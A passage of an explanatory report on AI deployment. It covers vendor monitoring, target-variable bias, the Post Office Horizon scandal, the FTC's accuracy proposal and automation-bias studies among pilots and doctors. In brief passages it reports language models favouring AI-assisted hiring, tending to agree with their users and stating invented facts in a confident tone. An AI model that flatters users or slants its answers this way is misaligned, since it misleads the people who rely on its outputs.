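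How often this motive decides a purchase is unknown. The hospital survey at least fits the idea that a group can be formally responsible for work without doing it. Chang and colleagues report that two-thirds of hospitals using predictive AI had a committee or task force accountable for evaluating it, and that a quarter named four accountable groups. Yet some respondents could not say whether anyone had tested the models.

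Paperwork also has a purpose. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) explains that US courts could not redo the work of expert agencies, so they began to require records and reasons that a generalist could review. This preserved some accountability, but the procedures accumulated. Changing one number in an air quality standard took three years and produced a 200-page preamble. The paper proposes that courts defer to agencies that have audited their AI tools for quality, fairness and accuracy. A director could similarly refuse to approve any file that lacks an error rate measured on the office's own claims, so that the manager would need the test to protect herself.

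### Vendors that also sell the monitoring

Some vendors now sell the tools for supervising their own AI. In March 2026 Epic announced Agent Factory, a platform that lets any member of a health system's staff create, deploy and monitor AI agents without writing code, according to *The VIBE-HI framework*. Anthropic and OpenAI have both announced ventures to deploy AI inside other companies, according to a blog article from the consultancy Thoughtworks. In the same week, Anthropic released a feature that evaluates an agent's work against the customer's criteria and corrects it before returning it.

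The case for this arrangement is that the vendor has better access and more expertise. It can see which version is running and record every input and output, which an outsider often cannot. It can also build a monitoring tool once and supply it to every customer. This lowers C in the model, sometimes enough to make it affordable. Mark Sendak, who co-leads a partnership that helps health organisations adopt AI, told a US Senate committee that most of them have thin or negative margins and depend entirely on their records vendors for technical help (Sendak, 2024). Without the vendor's monitoring, such a hospital may realistically have none.

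The argument against vendor-supplied monitoring is that it makes the buyer more dependent on the vendor. Thoughtworks contends that no vendor can credibly supply governance that recommends against using its own products. The vendor also decides what the dashboard shows. If the benefits office's tool began missing more wrong claims, the dashboard might present the fall in alerts as a lighter workload. A fault in the vendor's platform could disable both the system and its monitor, and an office that changed vendors would lose both.

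Thoughtworks sells advice to companies adopting AI, so it benefits when they want a second opinion. Independent tools also carry risks. The same article reports that a breach at Braintrust, an evaluation platform, exposed customers' access keys. The benefits office could reasonably use its vendor's dashboard if the office supplied the correct answers from its own checked claims, chose the measures and kept a copy of the results. It would have much less reason to rely on the dashboard if the vendor supplied both the answers and the measures.

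### Medicines, aircraft and AI

Relying on suppliers is normal and often rational. A hospital doesn't repeat the clinical trials of every medicine it buys, and an airline doesn't redo the engineering of an aircraft's wings. Repeating that work would be expensive, and the results would usually be worse than the original. But independent approval, incident reporting and liability give buyers reasons beyond the seller's word to trust these products.

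A regulator must approve a medicine for a stated use, or certify an aircraft's design, before the product enters ordinary service. This system works less well when the seller does much of the checking. The US aviation regulator delegated a large part of the Boeing 737 MAX's certification to Boeing's own employees, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

Some medical AI has independent approval. UW Health, a health system in Wisconsin, normally validates predictive models on its own data. But its AI committee does not necessarily oversee AI in an FDA-approved device if the hospital can't modify the model and its performance is well established, according to *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*. One example is software that looks for diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs.

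Other tools have no such approval. Some predictive models in US hospitals fall outside the rules for medical devices, though MedTech Dive notes that Nong's study did not show how many. The Coalition for Health AI has organised independent companies to validate models, but under current plans they will not test a model on a particular hospital's data, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms*. A voluntary White House accord of September 2026 includes outside assessment for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Vellante (2026) points out in *The AI control gap* that the accord creates no public authority with guaranteed access or the power to penalise. A rule the US health department proposed in December 2025 would end the model card requirement for AI in certified health records software.

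Incident reporting lets one buyer learn from another's problems. Drug companies must report serious side effects to regulators, and aviation authorities can order every operator of an aircraft model to fix a fault found in one plane. US makers of medical devices, including AI devices, must report deaths and serious injuries. But if the benefits office found a fault in its tool, it might tell only the vendor, and other offices could keep using the tool unaware of the fault.

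Even with all this support, buyers still check whatever depends on how they use a product. Pharmacists look for dangerous combinations in a patient's prescriptions, and airlines inspect and maintain their aircraft. An AI system's error rate also depends on how the buyer uses it.

Liability could give the vendor a reason to do more of this work. Akerlof observed that a guarantee moves the risk from the buyer to the seller, who knows the product better. But a contract may cap the vendor's liability at a year's fees. For the hypothetical sepsis tool, that is $150,000 of a $2 million loss. With the same probabilities as before, a $60,000 check at one hospital would save the vendor only $12,000 on average, so the vendor has little reason to look for faults that affect a single customer. It has good reason to test for a fault shared by twenty hospitals, because a single check would save it $240,000.

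## Why outputs are taken to be neutral and correct

Incentives and imitation can lead an organisation to buy a system it has not tested. The staff who then work with it may trust it simply because its answers come from a machine. This trust tends to combine the beliefs that a machine has no interests, that it treats like cases alike, and that its output is therefore correct.

An ordinary scoring tool has no interests of its own, in a narrow sense. The benefits office's tool gains nothing when it flags a claim, and it never gets tired or takes a dislike to a claimant. But the people who commissioned it wanted to find claims likely to pay too much, so the tool treats a claimant who is about to receive too little as a sound case, and no caseworker will read her form. Vendors can also have a financial stake in an output. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) gives the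 example of product recommendations, which users may expect to serve them and not a paying advertiser.

A language model can favour one side of a question without anyone having planned it. *BiasLab* (2026) tested models on workplace questions and found that they uniformly favoured AI-assisted hiring. Nothing suggests that self-interest caused this, and the bias may simply come from their training text. Even so, an employer that asks a chatbot whether to use AI in recruitment should not rely on the answer.

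The belief that a system treats like cases alike is largely true of a scoring model with fixed settings. Two claims with identical entries get the same score, whereas two of the office's fifty former caseworkers might have disagreed. The belief is less true of generative AI, which can answer the same question differently each time and can respond to details that should be irrelevant. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) compared language models' summaries of CVs under names from different demographic groups. In one pair, the model linked the candidate's background to an "innovative" workplace under one name and to a "communicative" one under another. A measure of how strongly the text conveys initiative gave the two sentences 0.97 and 0.06 out of 1. The researchers picked this pair for its large gap, which partly reflects the measure's sensitivity to a single word. However, an employer reading one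 summary at a time would not notice even a large difference.

A deployer can test for this by changing one detail and keeping everything else the same. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) used this method on 566 real CVs. A language model rewrote only the self-introduction to make the candidate sound more or less trusting of AI, and models then chose between the versions. An employer could do the same with names, ages or addresses.

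A tool can have no interests and treat everyone alike, and still be wrong. A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too high adds the same error to everyone's weight. Consistency can also increase the total harm. A caseworker who misunderstands a rule about housing costs gets it wrong in some of her forty claims a day, while a tool with the same fault applies it to all 2,000 claims.

### Why people both follow and abandon algorithms

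Two well-known lines of research seem to disagree about how people treat advice from a machine. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked people to estimate something, such as a person's weight from a photograph, then gave them advice and let them revise. Everyone got the same advice, but some believed it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The researchers measured how far each person moved:

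weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

People gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. On average, they moved 45% of the way from their own estimate towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from people. Someone who guessed 150 pounds and was advised 170 would therefore settle on 159 in the first case and 156 in the second. The preference for algorithms also appeared in forecasts of song rankings and romantic attraction. It weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

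In *Algorithm aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had people forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do. Participants could earn a bonus for accuracy and chose whether to base it on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, often their own. Those who had first seen the model's forecasts alongside the true results chose the model much less often than those who had not, even if they had seen it beat the human. They also lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a person who made similar mistakes.

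The main difference is whether people had seen the algorithm make mistakes. Participants in the study by Logg and her colleagues had not, and in the study by Dietvorst and his colleagues, those who had not were the most willing to use the model. People seem to start with a fair amount of trust and withdraw it when they see errors. They also give up their own judgement for an algorithm's less readily than they give up a stranger's, and they tend to trust algorithms less with questions that seem moral or personal.

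Neither study shows that people generally trust algorithms too much. Even the participants who thought the advice came from an algorithm moved less than halfway towards it, and those who abandoned the better forecaster trusted it too little. Trust responds to the errors people see, which is a problem for deployers. The benefits office's caseworkers see the tool's false alarms and may come to distrust its flags, but they never see the wrong claims it passes, so those errors don't reduce their trust.

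In a later study, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts. Allowing a small adjustment increased their willingness nearly as much as allowing a large one. An override button might likewise reassure caseworkers even if it gives them little real influence, although the experiment did not test that.

### How cost came to stand for need

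A value choice is easiest to overlook when it is part of the target variable, the quantity a model learns to predict. The best-known example is a commercial tool that US health systems used to pick patients for extra care. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), using data from one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015 that covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients.

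The programme was for people with complex health needs, but the tool predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Cost is a convenient measure of need because insurers record it for everyone and sicker people usually cost more. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. The tool learned this pattern and gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients.

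The hospital automatically considered patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3 per cent. At that cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to have about 26 per cent more illnesses to get the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

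The tool did not use race as an input, and it predicted cost about equally well for both groups. A vendor could therefore have truthfully described it as accurate and blind to race. The disputed decision was the earlier choice to rank patients by future spending instead of illness. A health system trying to control its budget might defend that choice, but a doctor who saw "high risk" on a screen would probably think it referred to the patient's health.

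The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which confirmed the result on 3.7 million patients and worked with them on a fix. When the model predicted a combination of health and cost, the excess illness among Black patients with the same score fell by 84 per cent. The study did not measure how today's products perform, but a buyer can ask what a score predicts and where the correct answers in the training data came from. If the benefits office's tool was trained on overpayments that investigators had found, its outputs partly reflect where those investigators looked.

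### Whether people correct a biased recommendation

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people making the final decision correct a system's slanted output. In the study, 528 people screened CVs for 16 occupations. The researchers simulated the AI recommendations, which let them set how strongly the recommendations favoured one race. Participants compared equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems’ hiring biases, study finds* (2025).

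Without AI, or with neutral AI, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. With biased AI, they chose the favoured group up to 90 per cent of the time. The recommendations influenced even some participants who rated them as poor or unimportant. When participants took a test of unconscious associations before the screening, they selected candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes 13 per cent more often, but much of the effect remained.

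The 90 per cent figure is the top of the range, and online participants have less at stake than recruiters. The study's design also made the bias hard to catch, because the candidates were equally good and only the pattern over many decisions was unfair. But real hiring has the same difficulty, because a manager who fills two posts a year will never see enough recommendations to notice a pattern. Biased recommendations are also realistic. *BiasLab* cites a study by Wilson and Caliskan in which language models screening CVs favoured white-associated names in 85 per cent of cases.

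*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2025) studied 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. They were just as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Their decisions were less biased by gender with the fair system, but their own prejudices still affected them. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers concluded that people need guidance on when to override a recommendation.

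In both experiments, the system's design affected the fairness of the outcome more than the presence of a human reviewer did. The reviewer may also be subject to automation bias, but even an attentive reviewer cannot correct a slant that is not visible in any single case.

### The Post Office and Horizon

The fullest record of an institution presuming that its software was correct comes from the British Post Office, which began installing the Horizon system in its branches in 1999. Horizon was ordinary accounting software, not AI, built by the company that became Fujitsu's British arm. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, entered each sale and payment, and Horizon calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. If the branch had less, the subpostmaster's contract generally required them to make up the difference.

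Some of the shortfalls existed only in the software. In one 2015 case, a subpostmaster was recording an £8,000 transfer to a smaller branch when the screen appeared to freeze. She pressed the key several times, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times. The receiving branch's accounts then showed £32,000, which was £24,000 more than it had received.

The Post Office usually treated a shortfall as a mistake or a theft. This was plausible in any one case, since some shortfalls were mistakes or thefts. But it meant that each new shortfall counted as evidence against a subpostmaster and never against Horizon. Helpline staff told many callers that nobody else was having such problems, so those callers could not see the pattern either.

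Lee Castleton, who ran a Post Office branch in Yorkshire, repeatedly rang for help as his accounts showed a shortfall that grew to about £26,000. The Post Office sued him. He represented himself and argued that the money had never been missing, but could not show what had gone wrong inside the Horizon accounting system. In 2007 the judge found that the system had been working properly and ordered him to pay the Post Office's costs of £321,000, which bankrupted him.

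Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud or false accounting based on Horizon's figures, according to the Law Gazette. The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions, so in those cases it was the alleged victim, investigator and prosecutor, and it had also deployed the software that supplied the evidence. It insisted for years that nobody could alter a branch's accounts remotely, although Fujitsu's staff could do so without the subpostmaster knowing.

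In 2019, in a case brought by 555 claimants, the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls and that its original version was not remotely robust. Fujitsu had kept a log of known errors, which the Post Office resisted disclosing. In 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing most of the convictions. The public inquiry reported in its first volume, published in July 2025, that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal. It also concluded that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that Horizon could make errors.

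The Post Office had some advantages that a deployer of AI may lack. A branch's accounts have a correct balance, which an investigator with the full logs can often reconstruct. A score for how likely a claim is to be wrong cannot be checked this way. But few AI deployers can prosecute people, and few would profit when their software wrongly reports a debt.

### The presumption that computers work

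English law made Horizon's figures harder to challenge. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 let a prosecutor use a computer record only after showing that the computer had been working properly. The Law Gazette recounts that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section in 1997, and that the Post Office had also wanted it repealed. After the repeal, courts applied a common-law presumption that a computer was operating correctly. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, published on Bentham's Gaze, explains that the presumption holds "unless someone can show why that is not the case".

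The argument for the change was reasonable. Prosecutions could fail on a technicality even when nobody seriously doubted the record, and a court can hardly hear an expert on every till receipt or phone bill. The Law Commission also believed that most computer errors are either obvious or caused by incorrect data entry. Horizon's worst errors were neither, and the false shortfalls they produced looked exactly like real ones.

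More seriously, a defendant needs evidence to rebut the presumption, and the other side usually holds it. A subpostmaster could describe a strange balance but could not inspect Fujitsu's code or error log. The Post Office's failure to disclose what it knew also contributed to the convictions, and under the old rule it might have certified that Horizon worked. But that rule would at least have required the prosecution to address whether the system worked before relying on its figures.

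The Law Gazette reported that in January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how criminal courts should treat software records, saying that Horizon had shown the presumption's limitations. The presumption was still in place in March 2026, when Lord Beamish complained in the House of Lords about the "absurdity" of keeping it (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). He and others were also concerned about civil cases, like the one that ruined Castleton. Global Relay's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* quotes the minister Lord Stockwood as saying that work was under way to bring the issue to its "logical conclusion".

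An organisation can adopt the same presumption without a court imposing it. If the benefits office suspends a payment because of a high score and asks the claimant to prove the tool wrong, it puts her in a similar position.

### IntelliVision's claim to be free of bias

Some vendors claim neutrality outright. IntelliVision sold facial recognition software for home security systems and said the software was free of gender and racial bias. In December 2024 the FTC alleged that the company had no evidence for this. According to the complaint, IntelliVision also said it had trained the software on millions of faces, but it had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variations of them. US government tests had found that the software's error rates differed by sex and region of birth.

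IntelliVision settled without a court ruling. The order bars it from making claims about accuracy or bias unless it has competent and reliable testing to support them. Sayyed (2026) treats this case and Workado's as examples of the FTC applying long-standing deception rules to claims about AI. The principle is fairly uncontroversial, because "free of bias" is a factual claim that a vendor can test before making it.

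### The FTC's dispute with Colorado

The FTC then took a much more contentious step in July 2026, when it published for comment its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The proposal rests on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC reasons that AI companies have led users, explicitly or implicitly, to expect the most accurate answer the technology allows. A company that deliberately steers outputs towards another objective without saying so may therefore deceive them. Ordinary hallucinations do not count as deception, although false claims about how often they occur might.

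The FTC cites data suggesting that consumers accept AI outputs unchecked more than 90 per cent of the time, according to Mondaq's *The FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy*. A company can avoid liability by disclosing its objective, but the notice must be prominent enough to change what people expect.

Colorado is the FTC's main example of a state that may push companies into such steering. The state's 2024 law required developers and deployers to avoid "algorithmic discrimination" in important decisions such as hiring and lending. In May 2026, before that law took effect, Colorado replaced it with a narrower one that comes into force on 1 January 2027. The new law drops that requirement and applies the state's existing discrimination laws instead (Arnold & Porter, *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough*, 2026). Developers can still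 be liable for discrimination, though not when a deployer uses the product in an unintended way.

The FTC also objects to the new version. It argues that fear of liability will lead developers to alter outputs quietly. It also argues that obeying a state law is no defence to deceiving consumers, and that federal law overrides a state law that requires deception. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, shares the concern about Colorado and adds that such laws could force companies to change what their models express.

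The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) and 20 counterparts, including Colorado's, replied that AI outputs "are not inherently neutral". Developers shape them by choosing the data, training methods and instructions, and often have to balance accuracy against brevity or safety. The attorneys general argue that correcting unlawful bias makes a product fairer without making it less accurate, and that customers expect a hiring tool to comply with the law. They agree with the FTC that companies should answer for what they say about their systems, but deny that a policy statement can override state law. *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, from the consumer lawyers' group NCLC, also rejects the idea that reducing bias must reduce accuracy.

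Whether a correction reduces accuracy depends on the target. Suppose two districts each send the benefits office 1,000 claims, of which 100 are wrong in the first district and 50 in the second. A perfect tool would flag those 150. If the vendor adjusted it to flag 75 in each district, it would pass 25 wrong claims in the first and flag 25 sound ones in the second, a total of 50 errors where there had been none. An office that did not know about the adjustment would have reason to feel deceived.

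But if the true number is 75 in each district, and the first only appears to have more because investigators searched harder there, the same adjustment could bring the tool closer to the truth while lowering its measured accuracy. The health-care tool is a real example. Changing its target made it fairer and better at finding sick patients, even if it became worse at predicting cost. Neither the FTC nor the states can settle such a case by appealing to accuracy in general.

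The EFF (2026), a digital rights group, argues that the FTC's proposal would make the agency a judge of which outputs are accurate enough, in breach of the constitutional right to free speech. According to Arnold & Porter, the FTC would probably answer that it is targeting misleading commercial claims, which the constitution does not protect. Moriarty reads the proposal more narrowly than the EFF does, as covering what companies claim about their models and not what the models produce. On that reading, a company could build a slanted chatbot as long as it did not imply that the chatbot was neutral. He also thinks the FTC barely makes a case for overriding state law.

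The two sets of rules overlap more for deployers than the dispute suggests. The FTC wants vendors to disclose when they steer outputs away from what the user asked for. Colorado's new law requires developers to tell deployers about a system's intended uses, kinds of training data, known limitations and later modifications. Deployers may also have to make disclosures of their own. Arnold & Porter warns that the FTC's theory could apply to a company that fine-tunes someone else's model, even if the company has little control over what the model does.

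## Automation bias in the person who checks

Many deployers count on a person to catch the errors that testing and disclosure miss. A caseworker who reviews a flagged claim can overrule the flag, and a doctor can reject a suggested diagnosis. Unlike the slant in the hiring and lending experiments, a wrong diagnosis is often visible in a single case to a doctor who looks at the evidence.

Automation bias, in which people accept an output instead of checking it, leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on a wrong output, as when a caseworker stops a valid claim because the tool flagged it. If she overlooks a fault because the tool did not flag it, she makes an error of omission. Complacency is a related term for watching a system too little because it usually works.

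### How a good record weakens checking

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed existing experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and argued that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. A reliable aid draws attention away from the raw evidence, so the person is unprepared when the aid fails.

Suppose the benefits office adds a language model that summarises each claim file, and one summary in 200 contains a serious mistake. A caseworker handles 40 claims a day. At first she compares every summary with its file, which takes five minutes each, or 200 minutes a day, and she finds about one serious mistake a week. She has other work to do, so she begins to skip some files and skim others. Nearly all the summaries are correct, so nothing goes wrong, and the checks seem less necessary each day. After a few months she reads the summary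 and glances at the file. When the next serious mistake appears, she hasn't formed her own view of the case to compare with the summary.

The caseworker never decided to stop checking, and she may have opened the file. People who follow a wrong output sometimes don't look at the information that contradicts it, but they may also see it and discount it, or look at it without taking it in. Requiring caseworkers to open every file would address only the failure to look.

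Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency arises when several tasks compete for people's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not cure it. People watch a system more closely if its reliability varies than if it stays constant. A vendor that makes its product steadily more reliable will therefore reduce the number of errors, but may also make reviewers less likely to catch each one that remains.

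### The flight simulator experiment

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the founding experiment on automation bias. Eighty students did a simulated flying task, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. They had to press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

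The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong instruction on the other six. The researchers told the students that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and map were always right. The rows below are derived from the average scores in Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA.

| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
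|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3 per cent for those without it. They also followed 65 per cent of its wrong instructions. (Students without the aid had no wrong instructions to follow, so all six of those events count as correct for them.)

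Over all 100 events, the students with the aid did better than those without it. The published abstract reports the opposite, which is true only of the events the aid got wrong. The aid gained the students about eleven correct responses and lost them about six. If people behaved the same way at other error rates, the aid would stop being useful once it failed on about one event in five. In practice, they would probably trust it less by then.

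On average, the students guessed that the aid was about 82 per cent reliable, when the true figure was 94 per cent, so they did not follow it out of a belief that it was nearly perfect. Those who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. Students in a laboratory have little at stake, so the exact error rates may not apply to pilots or caseworkers. But both groups faced the same events, so the comparison isolates the effect of the aid well.

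### Early clinical studies

Doctors make the same kinds of error. A 2012 systematic review by Kate Goddard and colleagues measured how often clinicians abandoned a correct judgement after software gave them wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) gives the range as 6 to 11 per cent, and cites a pooled estimate that wrong advice makes an incorrect clinical judgement 26 per cent more likely. Most of the studies Goddard's team reviewed still found that such software improved performance overall.

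A mammography experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in 2023 produced a far larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the results by the radiologists' level of experience.

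| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right (%) | When it was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

Radiologists' experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the more experienced radiologists did much better, but even the most experienced group gave the wrong rating more than half the time. The errors were planted in a simulated product, and radiologists may look less carefully when they know that no patient is waiting.

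*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) also cites some evidence from ordinary practice, a large study of older software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. Screening was less accurate with the software (AUROC 0.871) than without it (0.919). Automation bias is only one possible reason, because software that marks many harmless spots could also lower accuracy by prompting unnecessary follow-up.

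### Doctors given wrong advice by language models

A language model can give doctors a diagnosis with a page of reasons. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan that tested what happens when that advice is wrong. Forty-four doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which covered how to evaluate their output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual resources, and about 70 per cent of each trial group did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

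The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations given to half of the doctors. Assessors who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the doctors' reasoning. Doctors with error-free recommendations averaged 84.9 per cent, while those whose recommendations included errors averaged 73.3 per cent. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors who got flawed advice put the correct diagnosis first in 76.1 per cent of cases, compared with 90.5 per cent for the other group.

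These averages cover all six cases, but only three had wrong recommendations. If the errors did not affect the doctors' work on the other three, the average loss on the three affected cases was about 28 points. That is a large effect for people who had just been taught to look for such errors and were free to ignore the model. All the doctors in the trial had taken the course, so it cannot show how much the training helped. They all had access to AI as well, so the trial does not establish that doctors do worse with a flawed model than with none.

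*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Wrong AI recommendations made people significantly less accurate than they were unaided, and correct recommendations made a right decision much more likely.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA to study what happens when a model cites its sources. CORA is a dermatology assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and links its answer to what it finds. Forty-six doctors each answered 16 questions, first alone and then after seeing CORA's answer and citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. Thirty-seven doctors improved and one got worse.

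In 48 of the 736 decisions, the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong. The doctor kept the right answer in 31 of them, or 65 per cent. Doctors who saw no support for CORA's answer in its sources kept their own in 23 of 25 cases, but those who thought at least one source supported it kept theirs in only 8 of 23.

The comparison wasn't randomised, because the doctors judged the citations themselves, and a doctor who was already wavering may have read a source generously. The numbers are also small, but a gap between 92 and 35 per cent is hard to attribute to chance. The doctors had good reason to trust citations, even though in these cases the citations misled them. When most of the doctors rating a question found at least one supporting source, CORA's answer was correct 93 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent when they did not.

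Chanda and colleagues report a much higher rate of harmful reversals than the figure of about 7 per cent that Rosbach and colleagues found in a study of 28 pathology experts estimating the share of tumour cells in an image. Part of the difference comes from which decisions are included when calculating the percentage. The 17 reversals in the CORA study are 35 per cent of the 48 decisions where wrong advice could have overturned a right answer, but only 2 per cent of all 736 decisions. A deployer comparing two studies, or two vendors' claims about their reviewers, needs to know which decisions each percentage covers.

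### What makes the effect larger or smaller

Time pressure had a mixed effect on the pathologists. Rosbach and colleagues had them make estimates for 20 images alone and then, after at least two weeks, again with an AI estimate, with a time limit on half of the images in each round. The limit did not make the pathologists abandon a correct estimate more often, but when they did, their errors were larger. Under the limit, they also gave the AI's estimate more weight. Pathologists with more experience and more confidence in their unaided estimates relied on the AI less, while those who felt confident when working with it relied on it more. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor sign that she is checking independently.

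According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people also defer more as an output becomes harder to verify, and junior staff and non-specialists agree more often with wrong advice. A caseworker can compare a date in a summary with the date on the form in seconds. But to find out whether the summary has left out a relevant letter, she has to read the whole file, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

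Accountability can help, depending on what people have to account for. In later experiments, Skitka and her colleagues found less automation bias when they held people accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. An office that instead judges caseworkers on how many claims they clear gives them a reason to accept the system's output.

Fluent language is a plausible further cause, but the evidence is thinner. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that a confident tone, tidy structure and citations make people mistake polish for reliability. Language models also tend to agree with their users, and they state invented facts in the same tone as true ones. However, *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that directly tested whether fluency increases automation bias. Such a test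 would give doctors the same wrong diagnosis in hesitant and in confident prose.

Another limitation of the experiments is that their errors are common. Dratsch's team planted errors in 12 of 40 cases, and three of the six cases in the Pakistani trial contained them. Researchers have little choice, since a trial with one error in 200 cases would need thousands of cases to produce a useful result. But if the attentional account is right, people check least when errors are rare. A reviewer at work, who would see errors less often than the doctors in these trials did, would therefore miss a larger share of them.

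### Explanations

Vendors often offer explanations as a remedy for automation bias, on the theory that a reviewer who sees the system's reasons can spot bad ones. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which applies research on automation bias to AI systems that audit software, summarises some experiments in which explanations increased over-reliance and others in which they reduced it because checking the output was easy compared with doing the task alone.

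A benefits tool could flag a claim with the explanation "income appears inconsistent with household circumstances". This sounds like a reason but gives the caseworker nothing to check. If the tool instead highlights a payslip showing £1,900 next to a form showing £900, she can check whether the flag is right in a few seconds.

Studies of doctors also show mixed results. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared explanation formats in radiology and found that setting out the reasoning behind a diagnosis helped doctors find and correct the model's errors. In a study by Umerenkov and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium* (2026), explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors. An explanation from the model that produced the output is not independent evidence. To find out whether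 explanations help, a deployer has to measure how often reviewers accept wrong outputs with and without them.

### Deciding first

Another remedy is to make reviewers record their own answer before they see the system's. This is a form of "cognitive forcing", a design that makes people think before they accept advice, and *Trusting the Tool* lists it among the measures that reduce over-reliance. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research that supports this remedy. Both laypeople and doctors deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before judging for themselves, and they deferred especially strongly when they saw an explanation first.

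People can still show automation bias when they decide before seeing the AI's answer. The doctors in the CORA study all committed to an answer before seeing the model's, but they still gave up a right one in 17 of 48 cases. The order may also matter less in some settings. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 randomised trial in which doctors used AI for either a first or a second opinion, and both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources.

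People also dislike having to judge first. In experiments by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021), the designs that reduced over-reliance most got the worst ratings from users. The benefits office would have a more basic objection, because a caseworker who must judge every file before opening its summary saves no time. It could instead ask for a first judgement on a random tenth of the files. That would keep caseworkers in practice and show how often they change their minds after reading the summary, although it would do little to reduce over-reliance in the other nine-tenths.

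### Warnings and training

In a second flight simulator experiment reported by Skitka, 144 students worked alone or in pairs. Some were taught that they must verify every instruction from the aid, and half saw the word "Verify" on the screen with each instruction. Neither measure reduced errors, nor did having a second person to help monitor the instruments.

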